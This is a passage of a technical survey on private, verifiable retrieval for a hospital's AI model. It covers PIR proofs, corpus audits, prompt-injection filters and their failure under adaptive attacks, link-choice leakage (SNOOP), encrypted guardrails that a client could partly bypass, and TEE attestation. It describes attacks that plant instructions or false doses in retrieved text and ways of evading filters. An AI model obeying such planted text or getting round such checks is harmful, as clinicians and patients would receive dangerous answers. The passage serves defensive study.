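*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a search through a graph of similar passages was run correctly. On a million vectors, a proof took 50 seconds on one processor thread, over 1,000 times faster than earlier methods. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch a provider that skips retrieval or claims to have data it lacks. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cluster search was run correctly, including the choice of clusters, the scores of all the passages in them, and the link between the result and the text the client receives.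 *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs only when someone requests an audit.

| System | Is the query hidden from the provider? | What the client can check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated PIR with two servers, by Colombo and colleagues | Yes, if one server is honest | The fetched record | 1.11 s for 3.5 million keys |
| Two-round protocol with rounded embeddings | Yes | All scores and the fetched passage | 1–3 minutes for a clinical reference |
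| VeriANN, by Hui and colleagues | Yes, if the two servers don't collude | An approximate search, up to the list of passages | Seconds for about a million items |
| zkRAG, by Jiang and colleagues | No | An approximate search through a graph | 50 s to prove, for a million vectors |
| VeriRAG, by Lin and colleagues | No | An approximate search | 96 s to prove and 3 s to check, for 37 GB |
| VERIF | No | A cluster search and the text returned | 5.90 s to prove for 32 million vectors, 11.57 s for 8 million longer ones |

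The hardware and collections differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. The slower designs aren't always the ones that hide the query. When the search is approximate, the proof shows that the provider followed the agreed method, but that method may miss a good passage.

With the last three systems, as with an anonymous relay, the publisher sees the questions and could still filter results and count unusual fetches.

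### An authentic passage can still be harmful

*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* also claims that this kind of integrity limits indirect prompt injection. Once someone has audited the corpus and committed to it, neither the provider nor an attacker who can edit the corpus can insert new instructions into the passages that reach the model.

The claim holds for changes made after the commitment. Suppose an auditor approves the medical reference on Sunday, and an intruder on the publisher's servers doubles the dialysis dose on Tuesday. The digest still commits the provider to the correct dose, so the hospital's software rejects any answer computed from the altered corpus. The intruder can interrupt the service but can't get the false dose to the clinician.

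If a dishonest contributor doubled the dose on Friday and the auditor missed it, the proof works in the attacker's favor. What the client can conclude from a valid proof is that

received passage = Dᵢ

except with negligible probability, where Dᵢ is passage i in the committed corpus. If Dᵢ contains the false dose, then the client receives the false dose along with a valid proof. The same is true of a sentence that tells the assistant to leave out interaction warnings. The protection against prompt injection is therefore only as good as the audit, and the corpus scanners described earlier can easily miss a single altered entry.

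The hospital's assistant could make this worse by marking such passages as "verified", because a clinician may then reasonably think that someone has confirmed the dose. A label such as "unchanged since the audit of March 1" would be more accurate.

One digest commits the provider to the embeddings and the other to the text, but neither shows that each embedding was computed from the passage in the same row. A malicious publisher could therefore commit to a false embedding of the kind described earlier, and both proofs would still be valid. An auditor who has the text and the embedding model can detect this by recomputing the embeddings, so the audit should cover the search index as well as the text.

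### Who should vouch for the digest?

If only the publisher signs the digest, the hospital knows that the publisher is keeping to one version of the corpus. This helps against a hosting company or an intruder who controls the servers but not the signing key. It doesn't help against a publisher that lies in its own corpus or a false entry that the editors accepted in good faith.

Hospitals could also compare digests with one another, an exchange known as gossip. Colombo and colleagues suggest this, along with public logs and groups of authorities that sign together. If 40 hospitals hold the same digest, the publisher can't keep a separate, altered copy of the corpus for one of them, which ordinary PIR would allow. But all 40 might still receive the same false dose, since comparing digests doesn't require anyone to read the corpus.

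Only someone who has read the corpus can vouch for its content. An independent auditor would need access to all the passages to check them, and would then compute and sign the digest itself. A publisher that refuses to give customers a copy might allow an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* warns that without independent attestation of the digest, the protocol offers "the appearance of verification without its substance".

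A hospital that receives an invalid answer may also want to show a regulator that it is invalid. In most schemes, only the client can check the answer, using its own secrets. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (2025) describes a framework that lets others check it too and still resists selective failure.

### What happens when the corpus changes?

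Every correction changes the digest, and the auditor's approval covers only the old version. Auditing 300,000 passages again after each change would be impractical, but some digests are easy to update. In Colombo and colleagues' other single-server scheme, the digest is the product of a public matrix M and the database x. When the database changes to x′, the new digest is

d′ = d + M·(x′ − x)

The difference x′ − x is zero wherever the corpus is unchanged. If the publisher edits 600 passages in a week, an auditor who approved the previous version can review those 600 and use them to confirm that the new digest includes no other changes. This works well alongside a second editor's check of every altered dose, and it gives the hospital evidence that no unreviewed edit entered the corpus between audits.

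Other schemes are harder to update. Dietz and Tessaro leave updates as an open problem. In the two-round protocol, the provider must recompute the digest of each matrix that changes, and editing a passage usually changes both the text and its embedding. The researchers expect each recomputation to serve many queries, which is plausible for weekly updates but less so for hourly ones.

The hospital also needs to know which digest is current. Suppose the publisher corrects a maximum dose on Monday because it was too high. A hospital that still has Sunday's digest will reject answers from the corrected corpus. A malicious publisher could instead keep serving Sunday's corpus, and its proofs would still be valid against Sunday's digest. Colombo and colleagues note that clients of a frequently changing database need a fresh digest before each query, and suggest a public log with timestamps.

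An expiry date on each digest would limit how long a hospital could rely on outdated text, but the auditor would have to be available whenever an urgent correction came in. If the review takes two days, the hospital must either keep using a dose that the publisher knows is wrong or accept a version that no independent reviewer has checked. When a single entry is corrected, the best compromise is probably for the auditor to quickly review that entry and the new digest, and leave the week's other edits for the regular audit.

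## Can the client screen what it receives without revealing its query?

A planted passage that gets past the publisher's scan and the auditor's review reaches the hospital in plain text. The hospital can check it on its own machines without revealing anything to the publisher. But software often behaves differently after it rejects a passage, so the publisher may learn a good deal from the hospital's next request.

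### A small classifier on the hospital's own machines

One common check is a language model trained to label text as safe or malicious. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes one with about half a billion parameters (roughly 1 gigabyte). It reads the question and the passage together, because the same words can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news story.

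Rai compared this classifier with other filters on 659 examples held back from training. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 120 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair contain the same sentence, which is harmless in one and malicious in the other. A pair counts as correct only if the filter labels both passages correctly.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless passages flagged | Pairs labeled correctly |
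|---|---|---|---|
| Rai's classifier | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

A single check took 293 to 404 milliseconds, depending on the software. With the question hidden, the classifier still caught 98.7 percent of attacks and flagged 3.8 percent of harmless passages, so most of the evidence of an attack is in the passage. One model wrote both the training and test examples, so the classifier would probably do worse on real documents. Rai didn't test medical text.

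Simpler scanners are faster. Ahmed and colleagues use one that checks retrieved passages for known attack phrases in about 10 milliseconds. It can miss softer instructions, such as a remark in parentheses at the end of an FAQ entry that suggests a different style of answer. Such instructions accounted for eight of the 32 attacks that got past their full three-part defense.

False alarm rates depend heavily on the subject of the text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors, and the one that did best on ordinary test data wrongly flagged 31 percent of harmless prompts about security and related topics. Another detector caught 99.9 percent of attacks written in medical vocabulary and flagged only 0.16 percent of harmless medical text, but it flagged about 25 percent of harmless legal text.

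If the hospital asks 500 questions a day and fetches five passages for each, the classifier would wrongly reject about 65 passages a day at Rai's rate of 2.6 percent. About 12 percent of questions would lose at least one passage if the errors were independent. At the medical rate that Shire and Kim measured, the classifier would wrongly reject about four passages a day. Most alarms would be false in either case. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 7 percent of their best detector's alarms are real.

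### When the attacker knows the filter

In all of these tests, the attackers didn't adapt to the filter. Defenses have done much worse in tests where attackers do adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, attackers defeated all eight of the published defenses against indirect prompt injection that they tried, with success rates above 50 percent. In the other, attackers got past twelve defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) more than 90 percent of the time.

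Adapting an attack doesn't take much skill, because another language model can rewrite it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model revised each failed attack for up to ten rounds. A sanitizer that had stopped nearly all the original attacks let through a noticeable share of the revised ones.

Some filters withstand attacks better. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that judges each stretch of a document by its relevance. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings and planted two instructions on the document's own topic, one near each end. The attack succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on short documents and 23.2 percent on long ones. The hospital's 2-kilobyte passages are closer in length to the short documents. Two competing defenses also kept the attack's success rate low, but mostly by discarding text the model needed, which cut the model's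 accuracy on short documents to below 10 percent.

Filters also do worse when the payload changes what the model believes instead of giving it an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that use tools. After a filter removed suspicious text, attacks that tried to change the agent's goal succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for attacks that distorted how the agent read its observations and 12.1 percent for those that falsified its picture of the current situation. The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to evade detection.

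Rai's classifier misses almost all payloads that consist only of false factual claims. It labeled 298 of 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG attack as safe. These passages are fluent and contain no instructions, so they fall outside what the classifier learned to detect. The untrained version of the same model caught 14.3 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent after training. The trained classifier would almost certainly also label a dosing entry with one doubled number as safe.

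### Answering from each passage separately

An attacker can reword a payload many times but usually can't change the other passages the search returns. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana, et al., 2025) uses those passages as a check.

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately. If a passage doesn't contain an answer, the model replies "I don't know", and the system drops that passage.
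2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the ones that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model writes the final answer from that group.

In one test with ten passages and GPT-4o-mini, an instruction planted in the top passage cut ordinary RAG's accuracy from 77 to 49 percent. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy was 76 percent without an attack and 70 percent with one.

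Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed for this defense. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the attacker plants text instructing the model to answer "A or B", which seldom counts as a contradiction of A. They tested it on a version of the system that samples small groups from 50 passages. When the planted passage ranked first, it got into the final group 72.4 percent of the time, up from 61.4 percent for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the vaguer text was also less persuasive. They acknowledge that other adaptive attacks might do better.

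With a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, the ten-passage version raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. *CleanBase* reports a far larger slowdown. Batching may explain part of the difference, since Shen and colleagues had the model process the separate answers together.

This defense depends on other passages that answer the question. If only the altered entry states the maximum dose, the model answers "I don't know" from the other four passages. The system drops those answers, so the false dose is the only one left and wins the vote. If one other passage states the correct dose, the two tie, and the higher-ranked one wins. The two halves of a split-knowledge attack needn't contradict each other, so both could reach the final step.

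Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid writing a separate answer for each passage. Their system retrieves a few more passages than it needs, forms every possible group of n passages and represents each group by its embeddings. It looks for the group that lies closest to most of the others and builds the model's input from it. The method relies on groups without planted text being in the majority. If K is the number of retrieved passages and m is the number of planted ones, this means

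C(K − m, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With ten passages in groups of two, there are 45 groups. Two planted passages leave 28 clean groups, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. On one collection where attackers had poisoned 20 percent of the retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and accuracy was 71 percent.

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted text can move the result, but they measure this as a distance between embeddings. Doubling a dose in a text barely changes the text's embedding, so the guarantee could hold even when the clinician receives the wrong dose.

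### Sending passages out for screening

A small clinic may want another company to run the filter, but that company would then read the passages, which reveal the topic even if the clinic doesn't send the question. Rai likewise argues that using a large cloud filter with a local RAG system defeats the purpose of running the model locally.

Sending a hash of each passage isn't much safer. Anyone with a copy of the reference work can hash all 300,000 passages and look for a match. Hashing also limits the service to recognizing passages it already knows to be bad.

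### How a rejection reveals the query

If the hospital's software rejects a passage and immediately requests a replacement, PIR hides which passages it fetched, but the publisher can still see that there was a second request. If the publisher can run the same filter on its corpus, it learns that the first passage was probably one of those the filter flags. Rai's classifier is publicly available and performs almost as well without the question, so a publisher could easily run it without knowing what the hospital asked.

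If all 300,000 passages are equally likely, identifying the right one takes

log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18.2 bits

of information. If the filter flags 300 of them, one retry narrows the possibilities from 300,000 to 300 and reveals

log₂ (300,000 / 300) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 bits

That is more than half of what the publisher needs. The average leak is only about 0.011 bits per fetch, because only one fetch in 1,000 triggers a retry and a fetch without one reveals about 0.0014 bits. But this average greatly understates the leak for a patient whose clinician triggered a retry.

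A filter that flags fewer passages reveals more each time it rejects one. If the filter flagged 3,000 passages, a retry would reveal 6.6 bits instead of 10, but retries would be ten times as common. Fetching five passages at once weakens the inference, because a retry shows only that at least one of the five was on the list. The inference is stronger if the flagged passages share a subject. Among harmless prompts about security topics, Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 59 percent of those phrased like instructions and 25 percent of the rest. In a medical reference, a similar filter might mostly flag emergency procedures.

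A malicious server can do much better if it can change the corpus between requests.

1. It adds an obvious injected instruction to half of the 300,000 passages.
2. It watches whether the hospital rejects the passage it receives. If so, the passage is in the altered half. If not, it is in the other half.
3. It restores the text, alters half of the remaining candidates and waits for the hospital to send the same request again.

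Each step halves the number of candidates, so the server can find the right passage among as many as 524,288 in about 19 steps. If an ordinary retry has already narrowed the list to 300, the server needs only about nine more steps.

Both calculations are derived from the selective-failure attack, not from experiments. The 19-step search also requires the hospital to keep requesting the same passage and the server to recognize the repeats, even though each encrypted request looks different. Software that automatically repeats a request after a rejection makes this easier, but it stops retrying once a passage is accepted.

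A fixed digest and a proof that resists selective failure together prevent the search, because any answer computed from an altered corpus fails verification regardless of which passage the hospital wanted. Repeating a request against the fixed corpus gives the same result, so it adds no information.

The digest doesn't hide the first retry, because the 300 flagged passages can be authentic. A malicious publisher could also plant suspicious text before committing to the corpus, for example by adding a sentence to every entry on HIV. A retry would then suggest that a clinician had asked about HIV. An auditor who read the entries would probably notice, but each new version of the corpus gives the publisher another chance to plant text.

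### When an assistant chooses what to read next

An assistant that browses the web reveals much more, because every page it opens is a visible choice. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called SNOOP that uses these choices to infer information about the user step by step. The attacker runs a website and plants a link to it on a page that the assistant is likely to read. The site offers links on different subjects, the assistant follows the one that suits its task, and the next page offers a choice between narrower subjects.

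In their example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", and then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker learns what the agent is looking into from these two page requests, although the agent never sent the question to the site.

Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on four agents, each running on three recent models, with 500 questions from the Stack Exchange websites and 378 turns of conversation. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the attacker's guesses that were right with the share of the true facts the attacker found. SNOOP scored 0.89 for the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the users in the conversations. It needed about six rounds of links per question. When they replaced one agent's choices with random ones,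 the score for the Stack Exchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so nearly all the information came from the agent's choices.

The test favored the attacker in one respect, because Liang and colleagues placed the links on pages that earlier runs had shown the agents would visit early in their searches. A real attacker would have to get links onto suitable pages, but in the hospital's case, a single dishonest contributor to the medical reference could do that.

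Four existing defenses against prompt injection and data leaks lowered the scores by at most 0.03. They check for malicious instructions, forbidden data flows or actions that don't fit the task, and opening a relevant page involves none of these.

If the hospital's assistant fetches passages by PIR but opens the links in them as ordinary web pages, it is exposed to this attack. The safest remedy is to block those links. An assistant that uses only PIR can still leak information if it decides how many times to search. An agent like Korn's, which can search repeatedly for corroboration, would probably send more requests for difficult questions than for easy ones.

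### Keeping the requests the same

The simplest remedy is to fetch spare passages every time. If the hospital needs five passages and always requests seven, it can reject two without requesting more. At a false alarm rate of 2.6 percent, fewer than five would remain for about one question in 1,800, again assuming independent errors. The software must then use only those that remain, because another fetch would reintroduce the leak.

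The overhead of fetching spare passages depends on the protocol. With one PIR request per passage, fetching seven instead of five takes 40 percent more requests. In the two-round protocol with rounded embeddings, spares add almost no delay. PIR-RAG returns a whole cluster of documents, which usually includes some spares. A publisher that charges per passage would also charge for the unused ones.

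Spares don't help when the clinician is unhappy with an answer and asks again. To hide this kind of retry, the hospital has to send requests on a fixed schedule and fill empty slots with dummy queries. One request a minute is 1,440 a day. At PILLAR's fastest speed of 0.098 seconds per query, these would take under two and a half minutes in total. A verified query over a million chunks costs 65 cents, so 1,440 of them would cost $936 a day. A clinician would also wait half a minute on average for the next slot, and longer at busy times.

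An agent also needs a fixed number of searches per question. If the number is three, the agent must run three searches for an easy question even when one would do, and must stop at three for a hard one. The limit removes some of the protection an agent gets from looking for corroboration.

Liang and colleagues tested a similar approach for web browsing. Their software downloads every page linked from an outside page, whatever the user asked, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. When the agent needs something else, the software mixes that request with random ones. SNOOP's score fell to 0.39 for both the Stack Exchange questions and the user profiles. The agents fetched 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long.

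A score of 0.39 still does not come close to making the query private. On the Stack Exchange questions, the attacker still found 91 percent of the true concepts, though only 29 percent of its guesses were right. Someone who already knows a little about the user could rule out many of the wrong guesses.

The hospital can also replace rejected text with passages saved from earlier searches or with its own treatment guidelines. This sends no request to the publisher, but an old copy may contain a dose that the publisher has since corrected. If the filter can identify the suspicious sentence, the software can delete it and keep the rest of the passage, including the dosing information. The model may still read any part of the payload that the filter missed.

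Reporting a bad passage can reveal the query, just as retrying can. If the hospital tells the publisher five minutes after a search that the dialysis entry contains an injected instruction, the publisher knows what the clinician was reading. The hospital could instead send its reports once a month. At 500 questions a day, a report could then relate to any of about 15,000 searches, but the publisher could still infer that someone at the hospital had probably fetched the entry.

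The hospital could weaken even that conclusion by routinely fetching and screening random passages. With 500 random fetches a day and 300 flagged passages in the corpus, it would find a flagged passage about every two days without any clinician having asked for it. A report could then come from either a random check or a clinician's query.

If the hospital waits to report the bad passage, other hospitals will keep receiving it until someone does. A month's wait may be acceptable for a strange but harmless sentence, but if the passage doubles the dose of a blood thinner, the hospital should probably call the publisher at once, even though the call reveals one search.

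## Can a check run on content that its operator cannot read?

A small clinic that can't run its own filter might still want the publisher to check the passages the clinic fetches. Homomorphic encryption or a trusted execution environment (TEE) could let the publisher's computers run the check without letting its staff read the passages.

### An encrypted filter

Min, Lee and colleagues built an encrypted filter for companies that run language models on encrypted prompts (*HE-Guardrail*, 2026). These companies can't tell whether a customer is attempting a jailbreak. The filter withholds the answer to a harmful prompt without the company finding out.

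1. The client encrypts its prompt, sends it to the server and keeps the key.
2. The server runs both the language model and a filter on the encrypted prompt. The filter produces an encrypted score p, which is higher for harmless prompts.
3. The server compares p with a threshold δ and turns the result into an encrypted gate g, which is 1 for a harmless prompt and 0 for a harmful one.
4. The server uses the gate to combine the model's answer with a stock refusal, and returns the result.
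5. The client decrypts the result and sees either the answer or the refusal.

The formula for the gate is

g = (1 + sgn(p − δ)) / 2

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so the server uses a polynomial that closely follows sgn. For each token of the answer, it then computes

Z = g·Y + (1 − g)·R + ε

Here Y is a one-hot vector for the token the model chose, R is a one-hot vector for the matching token of the refusal, and ε is masking noise. The client reads the token whose position holds the largest value.

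Min and colleagues give an example with four possible tokens. The model chose the first, so Y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal uses the fourth, so R = (0, 0, 0, 1). The polynomial isn't exact, so the gate for a rejected prompt might be 0.01 instead of 0. Without the noise, the client would receive

0.01·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.99·(0, 0, 0, 1) = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

Ordinary software would pick the fourth token and show the refusal. But a dishonest client could infer from the leftover 0.01 that the model had chosen the first token. It could recover the whole blocked answer by doing this at every position.

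To prevent this, the server adds ε = (1 − g)·ξ, where ξ is a fresh random vector that it keeps secret. If ξ is (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client receives roughly (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The fourth number is still the largest, but the first can no longer be distinguished from the noise. For an accepted prompt, 1 − g is close to 0, so the noise almost vanishes.

This masking could be weaker against a client that sends the same prompt many times. If the noise averages to zero, averaging more replies shrinks it but leaves the leftover 0.01 unchanged. In the four-token example, about a thousand replies would probably reveal the blocked token. With a more accurate gate that reduced the leftover to 0.0001, the client would need about ten million replies.

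### How well the encrypted filter worked

Min and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on one H200 graphics processor and the filter on another. They tested three existing filters on 2,215 attack prompts and conversations from six families of jailbreaks. The encrypted filters made the same decision as their unencrypted versions 99.7 percent of the time, so encryption had little effect on their accuracy.

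The attack figures in the table are averages over the six families. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the model then gives a harmful answer.

| Filter | What it examines | Attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts rejected | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All | 11.0% | None | None |
| Llama Guard | The prompt, using a second 8-billion-parameter model | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
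| JBShield | The main model's internal state | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | Gradients computed from the main model | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

Llama Guard rejected more than 60 percent of the attacks but reduced successful ones by only about a third, because Llama-3 would have refused many of the rejected prompts anyway. The filter had almost no effect on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, which succeeded 16.2 percent of the time with it and 16.3 percent without it.

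Llama Guard can avoid the extra 140 gibibytes by sharing encrypted data structures with the main model, but the server can then handle only eight requests at once instead of 16. None of the filters delayed the answer, because each finished on the second processor while the model was still generating it.

Running the language model under encryption is the slow part. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 systems that can run models of up to 8 billion parameters entirely under encryption. But *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes existing systems as "far from practical deployment". According to ChainSafe's *Privacy in LLMs*, cryptographic methods can slow a language model by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

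### Screening passages instead of prompts

HE-Guardrail protects a company from its clients, so it would need several changes to protect the hospital from text in the publisher's corpus. The first is to do some of the screening before any question arrives. If a filter needs only the passage, the publisher can run it on the readable corpus in advance and store the scores. Encrypted screening is worthwhile only for checks that involve the question or the combination of passages retrieved.

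The server can't run such a check on every passage, because each question would require 300,000 encrypted runs of the filter. It would have to select the passages by PIR first, then pass the encrypted result through the filter before returning it. This would probably require a conversion between the two steps, because most PIR schemes encrypt exact whole numbers, while HE-Guardrail's encryption handles approximate numbers. The errors would also have to stay small enough to keep every word intact, which is also a difficulty for GoldenRetriever's encrypted document selection.

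The filter would also have to change, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful requests rather than planted text. Rai's classifier for injected instructions would be a better choice and has about a sixteenth as many parameters, but it would still let the doubled dose through.

The gate may be unnecessary for an honest hospital, which has no reason to recover a blocked passage by trickery. The server could return each passage with its encrypted score and let the hospital decide whether to use it. The gate is useful when the publisher doesn't trust the client. For example, it could block searches for a lethal dose without anyone at the publisher reading the question.

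A publisher using encrypted screening isn't alerted when the filter catches something, so it can't find and remove the payload. If the hospital responds to a bad score by fetching another passage, the extra request reveals as much as it would with a local filter. The system also assumes an honest-but-curious server, so a malicious publisher could skip the filter and return a reassuring score. The proofs for private retrieval described earlier cover matrix multiplication, but a filter involves many other operations.

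If a hospital receives its passages in plain text, running a small filter locally takes much less computation than encrypted screening. Encrypted screening makes more sense in a system like Pisces, where nobody reads the retrieved passages and the filter would have to process them before the encrypted model does.

### How attestation works

A TEE avoids most of the encrypted arithmetic by running ordinary software on decrypted text. The hospital can't see inside the publisher's machine, so it relies on attestation to find out which program will receive its question. Attestation usually has four steps.

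1. The publisher loads a program into the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called its measurement.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and ties it to the public key.
3. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker. It then compares the measurement with the one for a version of the program that reviewers have examined.
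4. If the two match, the hospital encrypts its question with the public key. Only the program inside the TEE has the key to decrypt it.

If the publisher changes one line of the program, the measurement changes and the hospital's software refuses to connect. The hospital also needs a trustworthy list of approved measurements. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a service that runs language models for Apple devices, the device sends data only to machines whose measurements appear in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log undetected. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar check against a log run by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. A public log makes it hard for the operator to secretly give one customer a different program.

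Attestation does not cover data that the program reads later, unless the program checks that data. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure critical data and never to trust anything unmeasured. In retrieval, a publisher could attest to a genuine search program and then load an altered corpus, or set the filter's threshold so high that it flags nothing. The program should therefore include a digest of the corpus and the filter's settings in the signed document.

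### Retrieval and screening in one TEE

The publisher could put the corpus, its index, the search program and the filter in the same TEE. The hospital would send an encrypted question, and the program would decrypt it, rank the passages and screen the best ten. It would then encrypt five that passed and return them. Since the program has the question, the passages and the customer's account, it can run all the checks that the publisher loses under PIR.

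The program in the TEE can also combine the publisher's information with the hospital's. Suppose an editor changed the blood thinner's dose two days ago and nobody has reviewed the edit. The program could detect that the clinician's question depends on that dose and attach a warning. It couldn't determine whether the new dose was wrong, but the clinician would know to check it elsewhere.

Screening inside the TEE also avoids retries that would reveal a rejection. If the filter rejects a passage, the program can replace it before replying, so the publisher sees one request and one reply as usual. The size and timing of the traffic must also stay the same, or the publisher could infer that a rejection had occurred. To prevent this kind of inference, Meta hides, among other things, the size of the traffic to its classification models, from which its staff might otherwise infer the models' decisions.

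The publisher may still be able to watch which parts of memory or disk the program reads. The simplest defense is to read everything for every question. The passages take up 0.6 gigabytes, and an index with embeddings of 1,536 four-byte numbers adds about 1.8 gigabytes. At a plausible memory speed of 10 gigabytes per second, the scan would take about a quarter of a second, compared with a few minutes for the private and verified protocol with rounded embeddings. ChainSafe says that hiding which record matched raises search times for a million documents from milliseconds to seconds. Some systems split the work. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026), for example, describes one that combines homomorphic encryption with a TEE.

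A filter that needs a graphics processor can run under similar protection. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for Intel and NVIDIA hardware, which the researchers tested with an 8-billion-parameter model. The system's attestation and encryption added less than 10 percent to the time the processor spent running the model, not counting any slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

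A small clinic could also keep using PIR and send the retrieved passages to a screening company that runs its filter in a TEE. The company could not read the passages, which removes the main objection to using an outside filter. If the TEE failed, the company might learn what the clinic was reading, but PIR would still hide the query from the publisher.

### Proving that the filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users can verify that a filter ran. The system is for developers who offer an AI agent online and claim to screen its replies. The developer puts a public filter in a TEE, then loads the private agent behind it. With each reply, the TEE can sign a document containing the filter program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user can check the document offline, and the agent's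 instructions stay secret.

A publisher could use the same arrangement, with its corpus in place of the private agent, to prove that a known filter had checked every passage in a reply.

Jin and colleagues tried to get past verification by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed document or the reply itself, and it caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE took 25 to 38 percent longer than running outside it. Creating the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The TEE server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only 19 cents.

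The filters were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard caught 54 percent of unsafe content, and only 59 percent of its alarms were correct. A fact-checking filter caught 81 percent of false answers, and 71 percent of its alarms were correct. Fact-checking is closer to what the hospital needs, but this filter took about 20 seconds per answer and looked up each claim on the web. Even if the hospital's question stayed private, a search for the dose of a particular drug would reveal much of what the clinician had asked to the search engine.

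Jin and colleagues didn't try to hide users' messages from the developer, who usually relays them to the agent. Their tests also used outside services for every model call, including those to Llama Guard. A private version would need an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and every model that reads the question or passages would have to run in a TEE too.

A valid proof also doesn't stop a dishonest developer from getting around the filter. Because the filter is public, the developer can test attacks on a private copy until one gets through. A malicious publisher could do the same with a payload, then deliver it with a genuine proof that the filter had approved it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

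### What operators of existing services can see

Large companies already run language models in protected environments and have published accounts of what their staff can see. Apple says its machines have no remote access or general-purpose logging, and that only logs and metrics it has specified and audited in advance can leave them. The systems that direct traffic see which model a request needs, but not the request itself or anything that identifies the user. A relay run by an outside company hides the user's network address.

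Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes similar limits. Staff have no administrative access to user data, even in emergencies, and by default nothing leaves through logs, monitoring or crash reports. If a product needs usage statistics, Google sees only anonymous totals. An outside firm has audited the design, and Google publishes hashes of the programs. But when it published this account, Google had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, so users had to rely partly on Google's own checks.

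Some of these services already filter text that their operators can't read. The security firm NCC Group (2025) included an "Output Guard" model in its assessment of WhatsApp's message summaries. In September 2026 the AI company Cohere announced that it would encrypt customers' data while its models process it. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere plans to open its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak the data.

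All these services are designed not to retain information about requests, so they can't detect patterns that develop over time. A retrieval program designed the same way couldn't detect a customer copying the corpus over several weeks. It could keep a running count inside the TEE, but it would then have to store information about past requests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for customers whose data it doesn't retain examine each interaction separately, although some serious risks appear only across several. To fill this gap, the company previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the system looks for patterns across related interactions while restricting staff from seeing the content. In the talk *Improving Safety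 with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues more generally that encryption and attestation can support strong safety filters as well as privacy.

Alarms from such a system can reveal a query, as can the hospital's own reports of bad passages, so the publisher's TEE would also do better to send monthly totals than immediate alerts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* (2026) therefore lists abuse-monitoring systems among the things users must still trust, along with the hardware maker and outside network operators.

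### How a TEE can fail

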